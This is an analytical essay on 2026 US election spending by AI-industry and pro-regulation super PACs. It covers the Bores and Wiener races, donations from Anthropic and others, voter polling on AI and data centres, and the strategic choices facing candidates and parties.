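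*Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) proposed a federal AI safety regulator and went well beyond the disclosure rules in SB 53. AI developers would have to meet minimum safety standards, with independent checks and steep fines. A court could order a company that repeatedly and wilfully broke the rules to stop development. Wiener also promised to fight preemption. Think Big was already spending millions against Bores when Wiener's campaign published the platform, so the attack had not deterred Wiener, the other legislator with most reason to see it as a warning. Criticism from his rivals had also made it risky for him to offer a weak platform.

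AI was still only one of Scott Wiener's issues. In its guidance on how to present the race to voters, his campaign emphasised that he could get things done, and mentioned health care costs and housing. Gazetteer SF reported that in August the campaign released a playful chatbot, built with Anthropic's technology, that impersonated Chan and said no to everything.

He also tried to benefit from the kind of attack Bores had faced. After the June primary, a fundraising email in his name warned that corporate PACs and "dark money interests" would "spend whatever it takes to stop us". 48 Hills (2026), a local progressive site, found this bizarre, since there was no Republican in the race and his remaining opponent was to his left on most issues. The large outside money from technology executives supported him.

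Wiener led that primary with 41 percent of the vote, ahead of Chan with about 29 and Chakrabarti with nearly 15, according to preliminary results in *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026). In November he beat Chan even though Pelosi had endorsed her (*San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, CBS News, 2026). He led 55.5 to 44.5 percent when Chan conceded, according to *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026).

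### Why the industry attacked one and spared the other

| | Alex Bores | Scott Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | RAISE Act | SB 53 |
| Position at the start | Underdog | Front-runner |
| Retiring member endorsed | Lasher | Chan |
| Main rivals on AI | Lasher also backed the RAISE Act | Chakrabarti wanted stricter rules |
| Industry spending against | $8.1 million | None recorded |
| Result | Lost, 35 to 39 percent | Won, 55.5 to 44.5 percent |

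Neyman believed that Leading the Future chose Bores partly because he was likely to lose. If so, Bores's loss and Wiener's win are better evidence of how the network chose its target than of how much its money affects elections. Fairshake had made a similar choice when it attacked Porter rather than Elizabeth Warren. An attack on Wiener would probably have failed, and might have helped elect someone who wanted to nationalise AI companies.

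Leading the Future has never explained why it didn't attack Wiener, so any explanation is a guess. The group may have found SB 53 acceptable, since it later supported a New York law that closely resembled that bill. But Wiener had also written SB 1047, which was at least as ambitious as the first version of the RAISE Act, so writing a strong bill was apparently not enough to provoke an attack.

The two races suggest that industry super PACs are much more likely to attack a state legislator who wrote a major AI law than an ordinary critic of the industry, whose chance of being attacked was about 6 percent even on a generous estimate. One attack in two races is too small a sample to give a reliable probability, but it is enough to worry a careful legislator. The risk would also depend on the race. A legislator who is already the favourite may be safe, while one who enters a crowded primary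 against the party's preferred candidate looks much more like Bores.

We can't learn much from Bores and Wiener about legislators who are easier to frighten. Both had got their bills through their legislatures before Leading the Future spent anything against a candidate, and both were too closely identified with AI regulation to avoid opposition by talking about other issues. The threat would most affect a legislator who was still deciding whether to write such a bill and could drop the idea before anyone outside her office had heard of it.

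## What counter-spending by supporters of regulation has done

A legislator deciding whether to write an AI bill has to consider the industry's threat, but she may also expect help from wealthy supporters of regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $44.4 million of election spending by super PACs that favour regulation up to 6 November 2026, and $27.9 million by Leading the Future's side. The second figure is probably too low, since Citation Needed later found $37.3 million for Leading the Future, but supporters of regulation still spent more. Over 40 percent of their money went to one losing candidate, Alex Bores.

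### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart's network, Public First, has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and two super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep and destroy you" if they even raised AI policy.

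In the earlier worked example, this promise of help raises r, the part of the industry's help that a rival donor cancels. Candidates give in only if the remaining help, s − r, is greater than c, what they lose by taking the industry's position. Public First had pledged $50 million, about half of what Leading the Future planned to spend, and Carson argued that having 85 percent of the public on his side made up the difference. His argument holds in the model if voters care enough about AI to punish a candidate who opposes regulation. If they don't, c is small and Public First has to cancel much more of the industry's money.

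Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February and gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated in July that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any candidate. Bloomberg Government's headline for the first gift, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), had suggested that the money was for elections.

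This condition restricts the network less than it seems to. If Public First Action would have paid for some public education anyway, Anthropic's money frees other donors' money for elections. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group claimed that total at the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from others. Like Leading the Future's totals, the $80 million figure is the group's own.

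Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). He and five employees together gave over $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The network could spend these personal gifts on elections.

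### The Guardrails Alliance and individual donors

The Guardrails Alliance raises money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and mainly attacks candidates the AI industry supports. Its super PAC and nonprofit had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Stan reported that OpenAI employees promised the alliance over $200,000 in July, although their company's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

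According to Stan, the alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led Brockman to cancel his second gift of $25 million. The employees' donations cannot have been the cause, because Brockman had told staff in June that he had no plans to give more. Complaints at work are more likely. If they did change his mind, they deprived Leading the Future of more money than Public First spent on Bores.

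The publicity that Leading the Future needed to frighten politicians also led other donors to oppose it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money and support candidates. He did not want AI companies to influence politicians as crypto companies had in 2024, and he gave to both Democrats and Republicans. Several donors said their main motive was fear that industry spending would silence candidates.

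### Where the money went outside Manhattan

Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina, in her March primary. Axios reported the next day that she led by a little over 1,000 votes and the race would go to a recount. She evidently kept the nomination, because *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) still listed her as a candidate in late October, although it placed her in California.

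At the earlier rough estimate of $1,250 per vote in a House primary, $1.6 million would gain about 1,280 votes, slightly more than Foushee's lead, so Public First may well have saved her seat. But Bores was the only candidate for Congress whom the industry had clearly attacked over AI, so Public First won an incumbent's gratitude in North Carolina without showing that it could protect a candidate from an industry attack.

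In Texas, two Republicans whom the network supported, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, reached runoffs in May and won them, but lost in November. Colin Allred, a former Democratic congressman, also reached a runoff in May, against Julie Johnson, a sitting Democratic congresswoman. The table shows how Gage records the network's main general-election candidates.

| Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
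| Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None listed |
| Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

The candidates' party explains these results better than their positions on AI do. Singer, a Republican whom Public First supported, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. The Republican losses were a particular setback for Public First, which wants both parties to support AI safeguards. In July it had launched a $15 million project to win over conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

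Groups that attacked candidates appeared to do better. The Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million on its first general-election ads (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The ads opposed two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez in California. Leading the Future had supported all three. The alliance later also opposed Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Jon Husted in Ohio. A newer group, Tomorrow Together, opposed six Republicans, including Husted.

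All of these candidates lost, which Gage describes as a record of 11 for 11. That counts Husted twice, so there were ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained over 40 House seats. One national swing could have caused all nine defeats, so they are not separate tests of the advertising.

Gomez is the exception. He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, so a swing against Republicans does not explain his defeat. Voters may simply have wanted someone further to the left, and the alliance split its $1.2 million among three races. Even so, Gomez was an incumbent Democrat who was attacked for accepting the industry's support, and he lost.

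### Scott Alexander's case for small donors

Supporters of regulation who cannot afford to fund a super PAC can still give hard money directly to campaigns. Scott Alexander (2025) argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a thousand such donors could matter a great deal because American politics involves relatively little money. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections, while Americans spent $12 billion on almonds that year. He reasoned that one or two determined billionaires can therefore distort national politics, but that a committed group of ordinary people might also be able to resist them.

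Alexander's model was AIPAC. Because of the $7,000 cap, a candidate who wants a lot of hard money needs many fairly well-off donors, since it takes 280 gifts of $25 to match one of $7,000. AIPAC has many such supporters, and they are committed enough to give.

Alexander thought effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, had a similar membership. Thousands of its members have promised to give away a tenth of their income. If a thousand of them gave $7,000 each, a candidate would have $7 million. Candidates prefer this money to a super PAC's because they control it, and even those in safe seats can pass it on to colleagues whose support they may want later. Alexander also hoped a visible flow of donations to Bores would make other politicians less afraid.

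His arithmetic overstates what a campaign can spend to win a safe seat, where the primary decides the winner. A campaign can spend only $3,500 of each $7,000 on the primary, or $3.5 million in total. Think Big spent more than twice that against Bores. Hard money does buy cheaper airtime, and a large fundraising total in the first months can attract endorsements even if the campaign cannot yet spend all of it.

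Career concerns can also deter donors. The public can look up who gave to a candidate, and Alexander warned that a gift to a Democrat could make it harder to work in a Republican administration. Some of the people most interested in AI policy hope to work in government, so they have a reason not to give. Super PACs also have to disclose their donors, but few of the largest donors are looking for a government job.

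### What a donation to Bores bought

On the day Bores entered the race in October 2025, Eric Neyman estimated that $85,000 given to Bores's campaign would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point. In April 2026, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would raise it by a little over 0.01 points. The table converts both estimates to the same units and adds his estimate for gifts made later in 2025.

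| When the donor gave | Cost of one percentage point | Effect of $3,500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | $85,000 | 0.04 |
| Later in 2025 | $105,000 | 0.03 |
| April 2026 | A little under $350,000 | A little over 0.01 |

The estimated cost of a one-percentage-point chance of changing the result had roughly quadrupled in six months. In his first calculation, Neyman assumed that a vote cost $300, three times the usual figure because New York is expensive. Spending $300,000 would then gain 1,000 votes, which he thought had a 1.6 percent chance of changing the result. That comes to about $190,000 per percentage point.

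He then reduced the value of a donation by 10 percent because the industry might respond by spending more, and doubled it because early money attracts endorsements and other donors. The result is about $105,000 per point. Gifts on the first day were worth more because campaigns like to announce a large opening total.

By April, donations no longer had the extra value of being early. Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending heavily, so Neyman thought $3,500 would gain Bores only five votes instead of 12.

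Another analyst rebuilt the October model, replacing most of the single numbers with ranges. Neyman had thought there was an even chance that the true cost of a point lay between $40,000 and $170,000. The rebuilt model widened that range to $36,000–$380,000. The analyst considered Neyman's overall method reasonable, but thought he had underestimated how much donations to Bores would provoke the industry to spend. The cost of a vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty, and the early bonus was mostly guesswork. Neyman's April figure also falls within the wider range, so the fourfold rise in cost is smaller than the uncertainty about the cost.

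These estimates apply only to small additional gifts. At $350,000 per point, the $19 million that AI groups spent for Bores would have raised his chance of winning by 54 points, but the actual effect was almost certainly much smaller because there was so much spending in the race.

### Did the promise of help weaken the threat?

Adam Kovacevich, the trade group head, told Rogelberg that Public First's network wanted politicians to learn that it would support anyone who led a push for regulation. Bores's primary was the only real test of that promise, and the network's spending in New York gives a politician who writes a major AI law good reason to believe it.

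A candidate who campaigns on AI regulation has less reason to believe that spending by its supporters will prevent her defeat, since most of that money reached Bores late and he still lost. Kovacevich thought the pro-regulation network had wanted to boast that it had elected a champion of regulation. The network also cannot spend $13 million on every legislator who sponsors an AI bill, just as the industry cannot attack all of them. A little-known state assembly member may doubt that either side would notice her.

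By the autumn, though, the industry's threat looked weaker. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter and had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The threat deters candidates only if the spending depends on their positions, and here Leading the Future was helping a supporter of strict regulation.

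Counter-spending was probably only part of the reason. Hashim and Irwin thought Leading the Future's founders had underestimated how much money supporters of AI safety would raise, but gave more weight to voters' desire for regulation. Anger among OpenAI's staff mattered too. Without Public First, Leading the Future would still have faced hostile voters and a donor who had stopped giving.

The promise of counter-spending also does little to reassure a legislator who wants to avoid conflict. A candidate in Bores's position may get as much help as she needs and still spend months at the centre of a $27 million fight between technology companies, which she could avoid by dropping her AI bill.

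### Making voters care about AI

Public First can also protect candidates by making AI more important to voters, so that politicians who oppose regulation lose more votes. Under its terms, Anthropic's $40 million can help candidates only in this indirect way. An advertisement about the dangers of AI that names no candidate may persuade voters in hundreds of districts to ask where their representatives stand, although it does not offset any of the industry's spending.

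AI became more prominent in 2026, but it is hard to credit the counter-spenders with much of that. In Manhattan, Leading the Future's attack made AI a campaign issue before Public First spent anything. Elsewhere, some of Public First's election advertisements did not mention AI. Hashim and Irwin emphasise a series of incidents involving rogue AI systems as a cause, and voters in many places were already angry about data centres.

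In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cautioned in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that larger shares named corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about her electricity bill could have called them a major factor without having an opinion about AI safety laws.

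### An arms race

Each side blames the other for starting the spending. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Public First's founders and Eliosoff were responding to Leading the Future. Axios reported that Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, just after spending heavily in New York. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favour regulation.

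If every dollar for a candidate brought another dollar against her, supporters of regulation would only make her race more expensive. The analyst who checked Neyman's model objected to his 10 percent reduction for this reason. In New York, Think Big's spending rose from $4.2 million in early June to $8.1 million by the end, while Public First's late money arrived, and neither side had any reason to stop first.

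After June, however, Leading the Future stopped receiving donations, while supporters of regulation kept adding money. The Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new gifts, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, whom no AI industry group was attacking. In an arms race, both sides usually escalate. That could resume, since Leading the Future promised after the election to continue into 2028.

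Supporters of regulation have also begun to make threats. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October Guardrails Action, the nonprofit arm of the Guardrails Alliance, warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to AI safety rules. Such threats could matter more than another round of supportive advertising, because they could leave candidates without a safe choice. Staying silent on AI is the easiest way for a candidate to satisfy the industry, but it is no longer safe if silence also draws an attack.

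Curi reported that some Democrats objected to the alliance's attacks on fellow Democrats and feared they could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. A political committee for Hispanic Democrats defended Gomez and said he had been fighting for AI safeguards. If he had, the alliance was punishing him for accepting the industry's support rather than for his record.

### AI money of another kind

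A candidate who accepts help from Public First may look like Anthropic's candidate. Bores had presented himself as the target of AI billionaires, but by the end of the primary he was also benefiting from millions of dollars of AI money. In his victory speech, Micah Lasher rebuffed the companies on both sides. In the worked example, this kind of association lowers r, because part of the rival donor's help only offsets the harm of being linked to that donor.

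The Guardrails Alliance may make this problem worse for Public First. According to Gage, the group told a reporter that it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic", and voters may not distinguish one AI company's money from another's. Help from a group with Anthropic's money could also hurt a candidate in a Republican primary. Curi reported in October that Trump's allies had begun attacking Anthropic and AI safety advocates.

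There is little evidence that the stigma of Public First's support cost any candidate a seat. Wiener won easily with that support, and so did several Democrats in other states, though the national mood helped them. Lasher's rebuff came after people had voted, so it cannot have affected the result. Candidates in close primaries, where voters pay attention to donors, have the most reason to worry about the stigma.

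### Whose interests the money serves

Some opponents of money in politics see no important difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic in a small group of companies, executives and investors with a clear interest in how governments regulate AI. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports other critics' warning that the safety campaign is designed to sideline American companies that favour open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A large company can also afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new competitor can.

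Supporters of regulation can reply that these rules bind Anthropic too, and that California's law places most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, not on small competitors. Public First also helped Wiener after he had proposed minimum safety standards and court orders to stop development by repeat offenders, which would be expensive rules for a leading AI company. The network has therefore not limited its help to candidates who want only mild regulation, though Anthropic may still have a commercial motive.

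Anthropic's motive still matters even to a candidate who agrees with it about the rules, because she is relying on the company to keep paying for her defence in future elections. If its interests change, or it decides that a weak federal law would suit it better, the help could stop when she still needs it. Donors with no stake in an AI company would be more dependable, but many of the movement's wealthiest supporters work for one or have close ties to its executives.

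Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Bernie Sanders, criticizes the established AI safety groups from the left. He says they are comfortable with AI development, worried about people who want to pause it, and "spending a lot of dollars to go after us." If he is right, counter-spending protects moderate supporters of regulation but threatens those who want to go further.

Rouhandeh found that AI-sceptic groups had spent under $1 million attacking Democrats, compared with $9 million attacking Republicans. Some of the money spent against Democrats targeted Gomez, which helped a democratic socialist. These figures suggest that attacks on the left are not a major part of the spending. But a group can also defeat a candidate by supporting her rival. Public First's $3 million for Wiener made the race harder for Connie Chan, who stood to his left on most issues, without needing to attack her.

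## Polls, pledges and testimony: what candidates and parties have reason to do

Most American voters want the government to regulate AI, but few choose a candidate based on the issue. A politician loses more by avoiding the subject when more voters choose that way.

### What voters want

NOTUS cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant developing the technology more slowly. Majorities were smaller in 2026 polls about regulation. In September, nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll two weeks later, most voters wanted new rules and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough (quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*,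 2026).

"Regulation" can mean different things. Public First, a polling firm that happens to share its name with the super PAC network, surveyed Americans in April. Two-thirds wanted lawmakers either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for the industry, according to a press report that the blogger Currier quotes. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, so a candidate it supports could claim to agree with many of those people.

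In the same survey, 44 percent said AI was developing too quickly. Half said so in a September poll of voters described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The two polls covered different populations, so the difference is weak evidence that opinion changed over the summer.

### How many vote on it

Far fewer voters pick AI when they have to choose one issue. The table compares four polls, including the exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

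| What voters were asked | When | Who answered | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one issue Congress should make its top priority | May 2026 | 1,500 likely voters in battleground House districts | 1% |
| The one issue local candidates for Congress should talk about, in the voter's own words | July 2026 | 2,779 registered voters | Under 4% |
| What drove their vote | November 2026 | Respondents to a Republican firm's poll | 1% |
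| How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | November 2026 | Voters in an exit poll | 56% |

The May figure comes from *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, and the July figure from a Pew Research Center report, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican firm Cygnal, gave the other 1 percent figure at a *Newsweek* event a week after the election, where he said AI was "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The progressive and Republican pollsters therefore got the same result.

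The gap between 1 and 56 percent comes mostly from the form of the question. People who can pick only one issue usually pick prices or the economy. Housing also got 1 percent in Navigator's poll, though plenty of people worry about their rent. People allowed to name any number of issues as major factors can include AI without leaving out another issue. None of these questions directly measures how many people would change their vote over AI, which is what a candidate would like to know.

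As a rough calculation, suppose 1 percent of voters choose on AI alone, and two-thirds of them want regulation. In a race between a supporter and an opponent of regulation, the opponent gets a third of these votes instead of the half she would get if both candidates agreed, so she loses about 0.17 percentage points of the total vote. In the earlier example of a close race, the target of the attack lost a full point, so a candidate who cares only about winning would rather oppose regulation than face the attack.

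The two losses are equal when 6 percent of the electorate votes on AI alone. If nine in ten of those voters want regulation, as they might if worried people are the most likely to vote on AI, the figure falls to 2.5 percent. The true share of such voters could well be near that range, so a few months of alarming news might determine whether a candidate does better by giving in. A candidate who keeps quiet loses less than one who openly opposes regulation, and loses nothing if her opponent also keeps quiet.

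When Buchanan asked respondents which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. That is a problem for a candidate whose opponent can tie her to AI money, though the answers don't show how many votes she would lose because of that connection.

### The data centre votes

On 3 November, voters in some places voted directly on one part of the issue, data centres. They approved 27 local measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to get them built, Mills reports. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

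Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the same event that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas voting for restrictions. These places may not be typical, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In a poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 72 percent opposed having an AI data centre in their own community. Americans had also become more worried about AI's environmental effects over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

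The results are compatible with the 1 percent figure. In a ballot measure, people vote only on data centres, so it doesn't matter whether they care more about prices. An industry super PAC can threaten a council member who wants to block a data centre, but when the question goes to the voters, it has no politician to deter and has to persuade the voters instead.

Politicians can anticipate these votes. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling. Abbott lost his election, and Shapiro won his.

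Candidates who oppose a data centre can still lose. In Utah's June primaries, the state legislator Karianne Lisonbee challenged the Republican congressman Blake Moore and made his position on a huge proposed data centre a central issue, Axios reported. Moore won. He had not opposed the project, but had stressed the importance of data centres to national security and said local communities should have a say over water.

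### Who says that candidates are afraid

The strongest testimony that the threat of super PAC spending kept any candidate quiet about AI regulation came from campaign strategists. In September 2026 *Politico* reported that Democratic consultants were privately encouraging candidates in battleground districts to avoid the subject because they feared "a tidal wave of spending" by technology groups. The report attributed the advice to strategists in three top-tier House races (quoted in Goddard 2026, *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate*).

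These consultants were giving the advice themselves, and they said fear of the money was the reason. They also asked candidates to stay silent rather than oppose regulation, and the earlier worked example suggests that silence is the easiest thing for a threat to achieve. But three races are a small share of those being contested, and candidates don't always do what consultants tell them. The advice may also have been easy to give because polls put AI at the bottom of voters' priorities, so a candidate loses little by leaving out a subject she would have mentioned only briefly.

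Industry super PACs did not spend heavily even against most of the candidates who criticised the industry that autumn, so the consultants probably overestimated the danger. An overestimate still deters candidates as much as an accurate estimate would, until someone checks it.

Eric Neyman's report from Washington is weaker evidence. He wrote in April that his friends in AI policy said Leading the Future's strategy was working, but he did not name them or describe what they had seen, and he was asking readers to donate to Alex Bores at the time. People who lobby for AI laws also hear many excuses that they have to interpret. For example, a congressional aide who dislikes a bill can blame a super PAC to avoid arguing about it.

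Brad Carson had even more reason to say that politicians were frightened, because his network raises money to protect them. He did warn of a "Death Star" at candidates' doors, but in an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, he said he had seen more AI bills and more discussion of AI legislation in Congress. Although he may have wanted to show donors that his side was making progress, he described this increase during the same primaries in which the industry was attacking Bores.

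Other accounts suggest that some of the silence had little to do with fear, since an office that thinks voters don't care about AI has reason to work on something else even without a threat. In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 percent put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, compared with 93 percent for the cost of living (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answer. Adam Kovacevich, the trade group head, told Michigan Public shortly before the New York primary that the main dispute in Congress had been whether to spend much time on AI legislation.

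Utah Republican Doug Fiefia has given one of the few first-hand accounts from a state legislator, and he was not deterred. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he said after winning his race for the state Senate, according to Axios. His case is weak evidence of how legislators in general react, because those who are proud of having resisted are easier for reporters to find than those who quietly dropped a bill and have no reason to talk about it.

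### What candidates did in public

Late in the campaign, Democrats raised AI in the kind of race where consultants had advised saying nothing about it. Six weeks after the *Politico* report, they began a $4 million advertising campaign that used AI as an issue against Republican incumbents in four swing House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Tomorrow Together, the Democratic group that favours AI regulation, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

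An outside group can campaign on AI while the candidate it helps says nothing about it. She then gets some of the benefit of the issue without making a promise that might provoke the industry. This limits what the threat achieves, because voters hear about AI even if she takes the consultants' advice. It also means she arrives in Congress without having committed to any AI law.

Candidates could also talk about regulation in general terms and still get the industry's help. In May, Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats in Congress, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said that AI needed regulation, for reasons including privacy, security, jobs and the environment, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). A cautious candidate could conclude that calling for rules is safe but that writing strict ones may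 not be.

This makes it hard to identify politicians who softened their positions. A politician who replaces "AI companies must pass independent safety tests" with "AI needs sensible national rules" has made a large concession, but many voters would hear both as support for regulation. Counting how often candidates mentioned AI would not show the change.

### Pledges to refuse AI money

A candidate who pledges to refuse AI money promises to turn down direct donations, such as a cheque from an AI executive, and to publicly reject any outside help. She cannot turn down a super PAC's advertisement itself, because the group makes it without consulting her.

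In April 2026, 14 watchdog, child safety and other groups urged Democrats in Congress to disavow support from AI super PACs. Their letter, Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), named five members whom Leading the Future had endorsed: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The groups warned them about the network's ties to the Trump administration and its support for overriding state laws that protect children. Gomez later lost after the Guardrails Alliance attacked him for having the industry's support, which gives other members with such endorsements a reason to take these letters seriously.

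Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went further and called on all Democrats to reject AI billionaires' money. In Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (1 October 2026), he said that progressives' effort to make a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC" was having an impact. He was judging his own campaign, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the OpenAI employees' complaints, which had already helped discourage the network's second-largest funder.

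In the earlier worked example, this kind of stigma reduces s, the value of the industry's help. If voters in a Democratic primary dislike AI money enough, a super PAC can no longer deter a candidate by threatening to praise her rival. But a pledge would not have stopped the attack on Bores.

As AIPAC's name became a liability in Democratic primaries, the group began to hide its spending, according to Sledge. The AI groups could do the same through their nonprofits. More stigma could make industry money less useful to the candidates who receive it, or it could simply make the money harder to trace.

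### Why a party might avoid a popular issue

A party has reason to campaign on AI regulation, since two-thirds of voters want it, but the industry can attack the party's candidates one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speaking up for regulation gains a candidate 0.1 percentage points of the vote and an attack loses her one point. Leading the Future had about $34 million in late October, enough for eight attacks at about $4 million each.

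If only one candidate speaks up, the industry attacks her and she loses nearly a point. If 200 candidates speak up and the industry picks eight of them at random, each has a 4 percent chance of being attacked. She loses 0.04 points on average from the attacks, less than the 0.1 she gains by speaking up. The break-even point is 80 candidates, and with fewer than that, each would do better to keep quiet, even though they would all gain if enough spoke up together.

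Party leaders can help by getting many members to commit at once, for example to a bill or a common platform. Once 80 candidates have committed, the rest can join without much risk. Casar asked all Democrats to refuse the money, rather than only those who felt strongly about it, for the same reason.

Party leaders have their own reasons for caution, though. They raise money for the whole party and worry that any donor they offend will fund the other side. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily both for Sherrod Brown's opponent in Ohio and for Democrats who had voted for a crypto bill. A leader who has to defend dozens of seats may decide that a popular issue is not worth the risk of similar spending against one of her candidates, even if none of them has asked her to drop it.

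This calculation is harder because Leading the Future supports both parties. If it had supported only Republicans, Democrats could have campaigned against it with nothing to lose, but now attacking it means attacking their own colleagues' supporters. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that the PACs were trying to get "some kind of uniform pro-AI message" in both parties. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, similarly said at the *Newsweek* event that he expected AI companies to play both sides as much as possible to avoid serious regulation.

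Voters do not associate AI regulation with either party. Daniller and colleagues asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on 12 issues. On AI, 22 percent chose the Democrats, 23 percent the Republicans and 51 percent neither. At most a third chose neither on any other issue. This could mean that industry money has kept both parties from making the issue their own, but it could also be because AI is new to election campaigns and each party is divided over what to do about it.

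Polls in September disagreed about which party voters trusted more on AI. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, Republicans led Democrats by 42 to 40 percent, within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that it was the only issue on which Republicans led. A week later, a Rasmussen Reports poll gave Democrats a significant advantage. When two polls a week apart disagree this much, many voters are probably guessing, and either party could still win voters' trust on the issue by taking a clear position.

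### The Democrats

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) has acted on campaign money more than on AI itself. In August 2025 its chairman, Ken Martin, won approval for a resolution calling for a ban on corporate and dark money in the party's presidential primaries, according to The Nation (2026). In April 2026 the DNC's resolutions committee approved a measure condemning dark money in that year's Democratic primaries. The measure criticized the AI and crypto industries, according to Jewish Insider's *DNC resolution criticizing AIPAC involvement in primaries voted down in committee* (2026), but named no specific groups, according to ABC News' *DNC votes down 'dark money' resolution singling out AIPAC* (2026). The committee rejected a separate resolution that named AIPAC.

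These resolutions could not have protected Bores. The party cannot stop an independent group from buying advertisements, and "dark money" usually means money from donors the public cannot identify, whereas anyone could look up who had paid for Think Big's attacks. Condemning an industry without naming its super PAC also let the committee take a stand without criticising any Democrat the super PAC supported.

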